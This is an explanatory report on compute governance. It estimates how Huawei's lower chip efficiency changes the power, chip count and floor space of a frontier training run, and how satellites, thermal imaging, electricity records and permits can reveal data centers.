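# Does a hardware efficiency gap make a rival's frontier AI training easier or harder to detect?

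## What frontier training needs and what outsiders can see

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Its developer trains it in a data center, which is one or more large buildings full of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, sells processors that do less computing per watt than those of the American company Nvidia, so a Chinese developer that relies on Huawei needs more chips, more electricity and more floor space for the same result. The efficiency gap is the ratio between two sides' energy use per unit of computing. The extra size may help a foreign government find the data center and work out what it can do, but the developer may also respond to the gap in ways that leave less to see.

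### From operations to megawatts

Training is the long computation that turns a network of billions of adjustable numbers into a working model. Software feeds the network text and other data, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do this, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and data centers. The worked example here, called the reference run, is a run of 10^27 FLOP in 120 days, about twice Grok 4's total.

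Developers do this work on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic of training and running models. The Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second (FLOP/s) on the 8-bit numbers that most frontier runs probably use, roughly fifty times the speed of the iPad.

No run gets that speed out of its chips for months on end. Chips sit idle while data travel between them, and a failed part can send the whole run back to its last saved copy. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run really gets, much as a car's average over a long trip falls short of the top speed in its brochure. The number of chips then follows from a short formula:

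chips = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

The reference run lasts about 10.4 million seconds. It would need about 49,000 H100s at 100 percent utilization, 97,000 at 50 percent, and 195,000 at 25 percent. So an outsider who has counted the chips perfectly can still be wrong by a factor of two about the training they support. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best attainable utilization as an open research problem for anyone checking on a data center.

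Data centers hold different chips, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips at a site and divides by the peak speed of one H100. Because H100e measures only peak speed, two sites with the same H100e can finish the same training run weeks apart if one has a much better network between its chips.

All this computing turns electricity into heat. A single Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 chips, draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. The electricity that the computing equipment draws is called IT power. The whole building draws more, because pumps, fans, chillers and power supplies also use electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total power divided by its IT power, so at a PUE of 1.3, every 100 watts of IT power comes with 30 watts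 of overhead. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for sites run by the big cloud companies and 1.4 for other sites.

Heat is also the main reason satellites are useful here. With so much power in such a small space, the cooling equipment usually has to be outside, on the roof or in rows along the walls, and its capacity has to keep up with the IT power inside.

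### How large the largest sites are

As of late November 2026, the largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power and almost 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The estimate for June, in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, was 946 MW. Such sites typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, which for Colossus 2 would be between 750 and 1,000 MW. The city of Seattle uses about 1,000 MW on average.

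Owners divide sites like Colossus 2 among many jobs and customers, so the largest data center does not necessarily host the largest training run. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. The site could finish the reference run in about 16 days at 25 percent utilization, but only if all of it worked on that run, which it almost certainly would not.

Record computing capacity stood at 100,000 H100e in September 2024. Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis estimates that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This rate is uncertain because it is fitted to only ten past records. When Epoch simulated the noise in its own estimates, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Record IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

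Better chips account for the difference. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and 2.3 times 1.4 is close to 3.3. A country that cannot get the newest chips misses part of this improvement and needs more power for the same amount of computing. One example is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power for 81,000 H100e, about two and a half times as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2. At 50 percent utilization, Horinger would need about 144 days for the reference run.

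### Finding a site, measuring it, knowing its user

Outsiders studying a data center have three separate tasks. Detection is finding the facility, characterization is estimating what it can compute and what people use it for, and attribution is identifying who uses it. News coverage of satellite images tends to conflate these tasks, and a government that does the same can end up knowing where its rival's data centers are but little about what the rival is training.

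Another Huawei site, at Wuhu in eastern China, shows that outsiders can find a data center before they know which chips it holds. Epoch had already found the site when it revised its estimates on November 6, 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the estimate of computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while the power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Capacity fell because Epoch now believed the site had far fewer of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and a large number of Nvidia's H20, a much slower chip.

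Attribution can fail even where the first two succeed. A week before the Wuhu revision, Epoch changed the presumed owner of the chips at another site, VNET Bayin Ulanqab, from the data center company VNET to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and marked the new entry as speculative. Deals between data center owners and model developers are often secret, and according to an article in Lawfare, landlords rarely advertise their other tenants.

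### Why a state wants to know

The simplest reason to monitor a rival's computing is to estimate its strength. A government that sets export controls or its own AI budget wants to know roughly how much computing the other side has. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, publicly estimates this in H100-equivalents and expresses hope that Washington keeps a credible secret estimate. Missing a few buildings does little harm for this purpose if the total is about right, but a systematic error about chips, like the one Epoch corrected at Wuhu, does much more harm.

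Verifying a treaty is harder. If two states agreed to limit large training runs, each would have to check that the other used its declared data centers as promised and had no undeclared compute, meaning AI chips in operation that inspectors do not know about. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, and inspectors who succeed at the first can still fail at the second by missing a hidden site. A good estimate of total compute helps less here, because a single missed site may be large enough for the forbidden run.

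The remaining setting is deterrence by threatened sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that each great power would rather disable a rival's project than let that rival gain a monopoly on vastly superhuman AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The measures they describe escalate from espionage to covert tampering, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centers.

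Every step above espionage on the escalation ladder requires knowing what to hit. Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly confident that states can find the targets. They expect a giant American project in the desert to be easy to observe by satellite, and they think that burying one would multiply construction time by three to five and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They also want states to spare data centers that merely serve consumers, which requires knowing what a data center is used for. Pictures of cooling units don't show that, which is one reason they recommend inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda also from 2025, makes stability conditional on both sides having enough visibility into each other and enough ability to sabotage. The efficiency gap could therefore matter strategically, because if it exposed only one side's projects,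 it would give the other side an advantage.

### Rivals that build openly and rivals that hide

How much outsiders can see also depends on whether the rival tries to hide its work. A company that builds openly has to inform investors, obtain permits and hire thousands of workers. Epoch could follow the construction of Colossus 2 from the clearing of the land in February 2025. By September it had counted 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and it later checked its estimates against a SpaceX stock-market filing that gave the number of processors and the power in megawatts. Chinese companies disclose less about their sites, but they aren't hiding them when they put up large buildings surrounded by rows of fans.

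Training runs are harder to detect when a rival tries to hide them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large training runs to stay in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts them. Under a ban, they expect violators to work covertly, for instance by spreading a run over many smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more (about 10 MW) if no one is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100e.

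A rival therefore tends to hide its training under a treaty and to train openly in plain competition. The threat of sabotage is an intermediate case, because the rival has no agreement to violate but has a reason to keep the location of its most important site secret.

### Three possible answers

The efficiency gap may make a rival's training easier to detect. A rival whose chips use two and a half times the energy has to build two and a half times the power supply and cooling for the same run, and outsiders look for both. Less efficient chips might require a conspicuous building for a run that would otherwise fit into an inconspicuous one.

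The efficiency gap may instead make training harder to detect, because the rival will not simply accept the larger footprint. A shortage of good chips gives its engineers reason to spread training over smaller sites, find methods that need less computing, and smuggle in better chips. Each of these leaves less to find, and an observer looking only for one enormous building could miss the run altogether.

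Or the efficiency gap may hardly matter. The reference run takes roughly 100 to 200 MW, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100 and utilization between 25 and 50 percent. That is ten to twenty times the size at which satellites already find most sites, so the observer would find the rival's data center whether or not its chips are efficient. It would still be hard to learn who uses the site and for what, but chip efficiency doesn't change that.

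## How less efficient chips raise the number of chips and the power needed

The best-documented comparison of Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's is between two complete machines. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 B200 chips in a single rack. In both, the links between chips are fast enough for software to treat the machine as one large computer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives their specifications, which come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The speeds are for 16-bit precision, meaning each number takes up 16 bits of memory. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second, and one PFLOP/s is a thousand times that.

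| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| Power, all equipment | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per unit of speed | 1.87 W per TFLOP/s | 0.81 W per TFLOP/s | 2.3 |
| Peak speed per chip | 780 TFLOP/s | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 0.31 |
| Power per chip, all equipment | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW | 0.72 |

To match the peak speed of Nvidia chips, a Chinese developer needs 3.2 times as many Huawei chips but only 2.3 times as much electricity (the efficiency gap). The electricity ratio is lower because a Huawei chip, together with its share of the network and other equipment, draws only about 70 percent as much power as an Nvidia chip. This ratio matters more for detection, because outsiders mostly see the equipment for electricity and cooling. The original SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*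 (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), puts the efficiency gap at 2.5 because it estimates that Huawei's machine draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's.

Comparing the chips at 16 bits favors the 910C, which has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that most frontier runs probably use. Nvidia's chips do, and they run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Epoch AI's comparison of the two companies' roadmaps lists the H100 at 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. If one developer trains in 8 bits on Nvidia chips and the other in 16 bits on the 910C, the theoretical efficiency gap approaches a factor of 4.6. The actual gap would be smaller, since developers keep some sensitive steps of an 8-bit run at higher precision.

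Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, handles 8-bit numbers at a peak of 1 PFLOP/s, about half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. With 4-bit numbers it reaches 2 PFLOP/s, against 13.5 for Nvidia's B300, a nearly sevenfold gap per chip. But developers use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, puts the gap at about fivefold when both chips use the same number format, and at eightfold to tenfold in the training performance that large clusters achieve in practice.

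Cunningham's figures also allow a rough guess at the 950's efficiency gap. In inference, Nvidia's GB300 (a B300 with its companion processor) is about three times as fast as the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory. Both use about the same energy per token (a word or part of one), so the GB300 must draw about three times as much power. If it also draws three times as much power in training, a fivefold gap in speed means an efficiency gap of about 1.7, and an eight- to tenfold gap in delivered work means an efficiency gap of about three. The older machines' efficiency gap of 2.3 lies between these two estimates.

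Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, widens the efficiency gap by less than Nvidia's advertising suggests. Nvidia claims 5.4 times more performance per megawatt than the previous generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) examines the tests behind this claim, in which the cloud company CoreWeave ran inference on DeepSeek R1, an older Chinese model. Rubin beats the Blackwell-based GB300 by 5.4 times only when each user gets 300 tokens per second, which the GB300 can barely reach. Up to 100 tokens per second, Rubin's lead is close to twofold. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises an even larger factor for AI agents in long coding sessions, but that is also for inference. Rubin's arithmetic units perform twice as many 8-bit operations as Blackwell's, which is a better guide to the gain in training. If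 the chip also draws more power, the gain per watt is less than twofold.

### Where the extra energy goes

Most of the gap arises inside the chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the 16-bit speed and rated power of each generation. From these figures, the B200 delivers 2.25 TFLOP/s per watt and the 910C about 1.1, a twofold difference before counting the network.

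Much of this comes from the transistors. Smaller ones need less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei increasingly relies on, can fit about 113 million transistors in a square millimeter, while Taiwan's TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Rubin. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030.

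Huawei can partly make up for weak transistors by putting more silicon in each chip package, either with larger dies or with more of them. It plans to double the speed per chip with each of its next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects transistor density to rise by only 20 percent over that time, so most of the planned fourfold gain has to come from this extra silicon. But two dies in one package draw nearly as much power as two separate chips, so packaging can reduce the number of chips in a cluster without reducing its electricity use by much. The gap in performance per chip can therefore narrow while the efficiency gap stays the same.

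Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to shorten the wires between them and save energy. Huawei reports that a phone chip it built this way in 2026 uses 41 percent less power. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

Memory bandwidth affects chip count and power less directly. The 910C can read 3.2 terabytes per second from its memory and the 950DT can read 4, compared with 8 for the B200 and B300. When data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle, but the chip still draws part of its power. The cheaper 950PR reads only 1.6 terabytes per second, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce in China and Huawei reserves it for the 950DT.

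The network accounts for the last part of the gap. Nvidia fits 72 chips into one rack and connects them with copper cables, which use little power but work only over short distances. Huawei needs five times as many chips for its machine, so the links have to cross between racks, and CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that in a coming system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, 5,500 optical units of a new type replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kW. That saving is about 134 watts per chip, or roughly a tenth of what CloudMatrix draws per chip in total, so better optics will help Huawei but can't close the 2.3-fold gap.

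### How much of the peak speed a run gets

These specifications give peak speeds, so the gap in practice also depends on utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends utilization above 40 percent for training, which becomes harder to reach as more chips share a model.

The figure is probably lower on Ascend. The same run needs more chips when they are weaker, which leads to more communication between them and more breakdowns. The software is also less mature. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is more than a decade older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers describe as unstable and badly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

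Huawei has since reported better results. It reached about 30 percent utilization when it trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. The newest measurements come from *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Huawei and Zhejiang University. The team trained a small model of 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) at 48 percent utilization on 64 Ascend 910C chips, and a model of 505 billion parameters at 19 percent on 384 chips. These figures assume a peak of about 706 TFLOP/s per chip. With the 780 in the table above, they would be 43 and 17 percent.

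The larger model was a mixture of experts, the usual design for frontier models today. It has many subnetworks, called experts, and passes each token through only a few of them. The chips spent 65 percent of the time computing and 31 percent waiting for data, mostly for tokens being sent between experts. To save memory, they also discarded intermediate results in 47 of the model's 51 layers and recalculated them later. This recalculation takes up computing time but doesn't count toward utilization.

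Utilization can be just as low on Nvidia chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for a training run on B300 chips at its normal pace, and an average of 18 percent including slow restarts. Beam activates only some of its parameters for each token, like the larger model of Sun and colleagues. The two runs differ in too many ways to compare the chips fairly, but they suggest that 40 percent is optimistic for this kind of model, whoever makes the chips. Utilization is likely lower on Ascend, but how much lower is uncertain.

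Breakdowns reduce the useful work further. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides a model's training FLOP by the utilization while the run is working and then by the share of time that is productive. Some published utilization figures leave out the time lost to breakdowns. Cunningham assumes a large Chinese cluster makes progress 40 to 75 percent of the time. At Pangu Ultra's 30 percent utilization while running, overall utilization would be 12 to 22 percent.

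The largest documented training run on Chinese chips is that of LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reported in June 2026 that Meituan had trained it from scratch on 50,000 of them. Meituan did not name the chips' maker, but Cunningham infers from their small memory that they were probably Ascend 910B-class chips, which are a generation older than the 910C and half as fast. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token, so Cunningham estimates that the run took 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the reference run, and would have lasted about 33 days. At the same speed per chip, the reference run would need 1.4 million such chips for 120 days.

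Other work on Ascend is smaller still. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes a team that used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for post-training, the additional training that follows a model's main run. At CloudMatrix's power per chip, those chips would draw about 1.5 MW. So developers can train very large models on Chinese chips, but no known run on them has used nearly as much computing as the reference run.

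### The reference run on both machines

The formula for the number of chips has a counterpart for power:

chips = C ÷ (T × U × F)

facility power = C ÷ (T × U × E) × PUE

C is the run's total FLOP, T is its length in seconds, U is the utilization, F is the peak speed of one chip, and E is the peak speed per watt of IT power. Calculating E requires the power of the whole machine, including its network and storage, not only the chip's rated power. E is about 0.54 TFLOP/s per watt for CloudMatrix 384 and about 1.24 for GB200 NVL72.

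At 40 percent utilization, the reference run needs hardware with a combined peak of about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That takes 96,000 Nvidia chips in 1,340 racks, which draw 145 kW each, or 195 MW of IT power in total. The same run takes 309,000 Huawei chips in about 800 CloudMatrix systems, which draw 450 MW. If utilization falls to 30 percent, the Huawei cluster grows to about 410,000 chips and 600 MW.

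| Machine | Utilization | Chips | IT power | Facility power at PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 40% | 96,000 | 195 MW | 235 MW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 20% | 193,000 | 390 MW | 470 MW |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 40% | 309,000 | 450 MW | 540 MW |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 30% | 410,000 | 600 MW | 720 MW |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 20% | 620,000 | 900 MW | 1,080 MW |

Low utilization can raise power needs nearly as much as inefficient chips do. An Nvidia cluster at 20 percent utilization draws 390 MW, not much less than a Huawei cluster at 40 percent. An outsider who knows only a site's power draw therefore can't tell whether it runs efficient chips at low utilization or less efficient chips at higher utilization.

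All these figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who could do the entire run in 8 bits on Nvidia's machines would need only about 48,000 chips and just under 100 MW, again at 40 percent utilization. The 600 MW Huawei case uses about six times as much power, which is about the largest gap the specifications can support.

The length of the training run matters as much as the hardware, because doubling it halves the chips and power needed. A developer with CloudMatrix machines could therefore use the same 195 MW as its Nvidia-equipped competitor by training for 276 days instead of 120, finishing five months later. That is a serious delay in a fast-moving field, but a government that cares more about secrecy than speed might accept it.

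Besides the final training run, developers need chips to try out designs on smaller models, test their data and do post-training. Cunningham suggests that the final run may take a fifth or less of a project's total computing. The other work doesn't all have to happen at the same site or time.

### From megawatts to buildings

More power requires more cooling equipment. Colossus 2 has 121 chillers for about 200 MW. At that ratio, the reference run would need about 120 chillers with Nvidia's machines, 270 with Huawei's at 40 percent utilization, and 360 with Huawei's at 30 percent.

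Climate and data center design can change these numbers. DeepSeek plans to add 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing capacity at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, where the average temperature is about 4°C and cold air does part of the cooling, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. Data centers using Nvidia's Rubin chips can also save power on cooling. Ibarra and colleagues note that Rubin can run on cooling water as warm as 45°C, so a purpose-built data center could do without chillers, though it would still need equipment to release the heat outdoors.

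PUE can therefore narrow or widen the difference between the two sites. With a PUE of 1.1 for Huawei's site and 1.4 for Nvidia's, the sites draw 495 and 273 MW, and the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.8. If the PUE values are swapped, the ratio rises to 2.9. A more efficient building can offset part of the chips' inefficiency, but Huawei's site draws far more power even at the lower ratio.

Both sites would need a large substation, but the Huawei site's would be larger. Substations usually stand in the open and contain the transformers that lower the voltage of the grid's power lines to what a site can use. If each transformer handled 100 MW, the Nvidia site at 235 MW would need three and the Huawei site at 540 MW would need six, plus spares.

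The gap is larger in floor area than in power, because Huawei spreads its chips across more racks. CloudMatrix draws about 35 kW per rack, while NVL72 draws 145 kW. At 40 percent utilization, the reference run would fill about 12,900 Huawei racks but only 1,340 Nvidia racks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) reports that a newer Huawei system fits 160 cabinets on 1,000 square meters. At the same spacing, the Huawei racks would cover about 80,000 square meters, or eleven soccer fields, and the Nvidia racks a little over one field. The true ratio is smaller, because Nvidia clusters also need racks for the network between machines, and the size of the power and cooling rooms depends on megawatts rather than the number of racks.

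The Ascend 950 takes up less room. In the system that Tom's Hardware describes, 8,192 chips deliver 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. At 40 percent utilization, the reference run would need about 240,000 of these chips, which would occupy 30,000 square meters.

More floor space doesn't always make a site easier to notice, because equipment that packs less power into each rack can go into ordinary buildings. According to the Chinese trade article *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶然, 2026), Huawei sells an air-cooled system, the Atlas 850E, that fits into standard racks in existing data centers. It links at most 96 chips, which makes it a poor choice for a giant training run, but a developer could use such machines for smaller jobs without putting up a new building.

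### What changes when Nvidia improves

Epoch AI expects the gap in performance per chip, measured with 4-bit numbers, to grow from a factor of about 7 today to about 17.5 in 2027. This growth comes from Nvidia's move to Rubin, so it does not increase the power that Chinese training needs or make it more conspicuous. The reference run would still take 450 MW on CloudMatrix machines at 40 percent utilization.

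For the same reason, a given run on Huawei's chips takes less power as the chips improve. Their 16-bit speed rose from 0.83 TFLOP/s per watt for the Ascend 910A of 2019 to about 1.1 for the 910C of 2024. That is slow progress, but Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses only about a third as much energy per token as the 910C in inference. TechNode reports that Huawei has also brought forward the release of the Ascend 960, with the first version due in early 2027. The 960 will be about twice as fast as the 950, which would reduce the figure of 17.5 to about nine.

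A widening gap does raise the power a rival needs to keep up. Suppose that Nvidia's efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the average rate for AI hardware, and that Huawei's doesn't improve. After two years, the reference run would take 100 MW on Nvidia's chips instead of 195 MW, and the efficiency gap would have grown from a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. American developers would use the same 195 MW for a run twice as large rather than cut their power use, and a Chinese developer with CloudMatrix machines would need 900 MW to match it.

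Whether the gap to Nvidia matters depends on what the observer is looking for. If a treaty forbids training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, only the efficiency of the rival's own chips matters. Each improvement by Huawei then makes a forbidden run easier to hide, even if the gap to Nvidia keeps growing. In open competition, the compute needed to match the largest runs rises as the leader advances, so a rival that falls behind on efficiency has to build ever larger sites or give up on matching those runs.

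### What changes when chips are scarce

So far the calculation has taken the run as fixed and asked how much hardware it needs. That makes sense for a developer that can buy as many chips as it likes. In China, Patel and colleagues argue, electricity is plentiful and advanced chips are the bottleneck, which is also why Huawei could afford a design that spends power so freely. For a developer with a fixed stock of N chips, the formula works the other way round:

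C = N × T × U × F

Using slower chips now leads to a smaller training run rather than a larger building. With 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips at 30 percent utilization, a developer could complete about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days and would draw 146 MW of IT power. With 100,000 B200 chips at 40 percent utilization, it could complete 10^27 FLOP in the same time and would draw 201 MW. For the same number of chips, the site with the less efficient hardware needs less power because each Huawei chip draws less.

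CloudMatrix systems are scarce. The reference run would need about 800 of them at 40 percent utilization, or 1,070 at 30 percent. TechNode reports that customers had installed somewhat more than 1,000 in total by September 2026. These are spread among internet companies, telephone operators, banks, hospitals and others, so a single developer would have to gather nearly all of them in one place. Production is growing, but limited memory supply is slowing that growth.

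Chinese developers have responded by using the two makes of chip for different work. In Cunningham's assessment, DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's leading developers, still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes what would be one of the largest known groups of Ascend chips. With 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at 30 percent utilization, DeepSeek could finish the reference run in about 240 days. But according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), DeepSeek does not currently intend to train on them, and component shortages may stretch delivery beyond a year. An observer who correctly identified the chips would still be wrong to assume a training run.

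A developer can also choose a model that needs less computing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not published the amount of training data. Cunningham assumes the same amount as for LongCat and estimates that training took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fortieth of the reference run. A 120-day run of that size would take about 9,900 chips and 14 MW on CloudMatrix machines at 30 percent utilization, or 2,300 chips and 5 MW on Nvidia's machines at 40 percent. Outsiders can find most sites of about 10 MW or more if nobody hides them, so for a run of this size, the choice of chip could determine whether they notice the data center.

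## How data centers are found, and at what size they can be missed

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a news report, a company announcement or a post on social media. These often name only a town or county, so its researchers search satellite images of the area for the building. In Madison County, Mississippi, where Amazon reportedly had new data centers, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that looked like an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A government has better satellites than Epoch, and spies as well, but it has to combine the same kinds of evidence, because each kind misses something.

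### Satellite images

An analyst needs images in which each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less to recognize the main parts of a data center, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, one set covering all of China would cost more than $140 million, so private researchers first look for clues to a data center's location.

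Epoch distinguishes a data center from a warehouse or factory by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. Cooling equipment appears as boxes with fans on top. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, while cooling towers, which usually release heat by evaporating water, have a few large ones. Backup generators are narrow boxes without fans that stand in rows along the building. An American substation is a gray yard full of metal frames, but a Chinese one is often inside its own building, so the analyst has to look for the cables coming out. A huge building with trucks around its edges and none of this equipment is probably a warehouse.

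Some data centers lack the most telling of these features. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without any obvious fans outside, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which used aerial and satellite images to check a list of known American sites, warns that some facilities may be too new to appear in them. Scher and Thiergart point out that even a perfect image of the outside is unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI or for storing email and videos.

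### Heat and electricity

Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation to show how warm a surface is. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow range of temperatures day and night, because chips in a data center run around the clock. Thermal images also help show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax, an energy data company, flew a drone with a thermal camera over a new 50 MW building at the Vineland data center, which had a reported startup date of October 2025. The cooling units were already on the roof, but they were all cold, so the building was not yet running.

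A foreign government can't count on flying drones over its rival's data centers, and thermal images from satellites are much coarser than those from drones. Each pixel from the American satellite Landsat-8 is 100 meters across, about the size of a data hall. Pixels from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, are 3.5 meters across. FAS expects that to be enough to show useful details of buildings, but leaves testing it on data centers to future research.

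Electricity records can help identify a data center because its consumption is high and nearly flat, whereas most buildings use less power at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with an estimated 10,275 MW in total, or 75 MW each on average. The records also belong to the utility, and a rival's utility has no reason to share them.

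Power lines are easier to observe from abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that public satellite images show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data center. According to the paper, buried lines are unlikely to supply any large data center today, and governments will probably share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, which would help an international inspectorate.

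Information about the power grid can help narrow the search for data centers. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) divides the country into hexagons and classifies those with known data centers by how much power the data centers use. A program trained only on features of the grid, such as the distance to transmission lines, substations and power plants, helped separate hexagons with at least 20 MW of data centers from those with no more than 5 MW, and left only 3 of 194 hexagons uncertain. Each hexagon covers roughly 1,800 square kilometers, so the method can suggest a region to search but not a specific building.

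Intercepting communications is less promising. Chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, but mostly over the data center's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten expect only modest external traffic, and an operator who wants to hide the run can disconnect the data center from outside networks altogether.

### Documents and people

Backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit. The permit lists the number of generators and their capacity, and the application often includes blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Epoch uses documents like these, along with satellite images and company statements, to find data centers. By December 3, 2026, it had found sites with an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent. Most of the rest is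 probably not hidden. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and many data centers below 100 MW attract little press.

China publishes less, but enough for outsiders to study its data centers. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, maps the country's AI data centers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang government documents about data center projects. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking with suppliers, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. A site with less efficient chips has to order more power and cooling equipment, so it leaves more supplier records.

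Sales records can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. Epoch had counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because the reference run would need only a tenth to a third of that number, depending on the chips.

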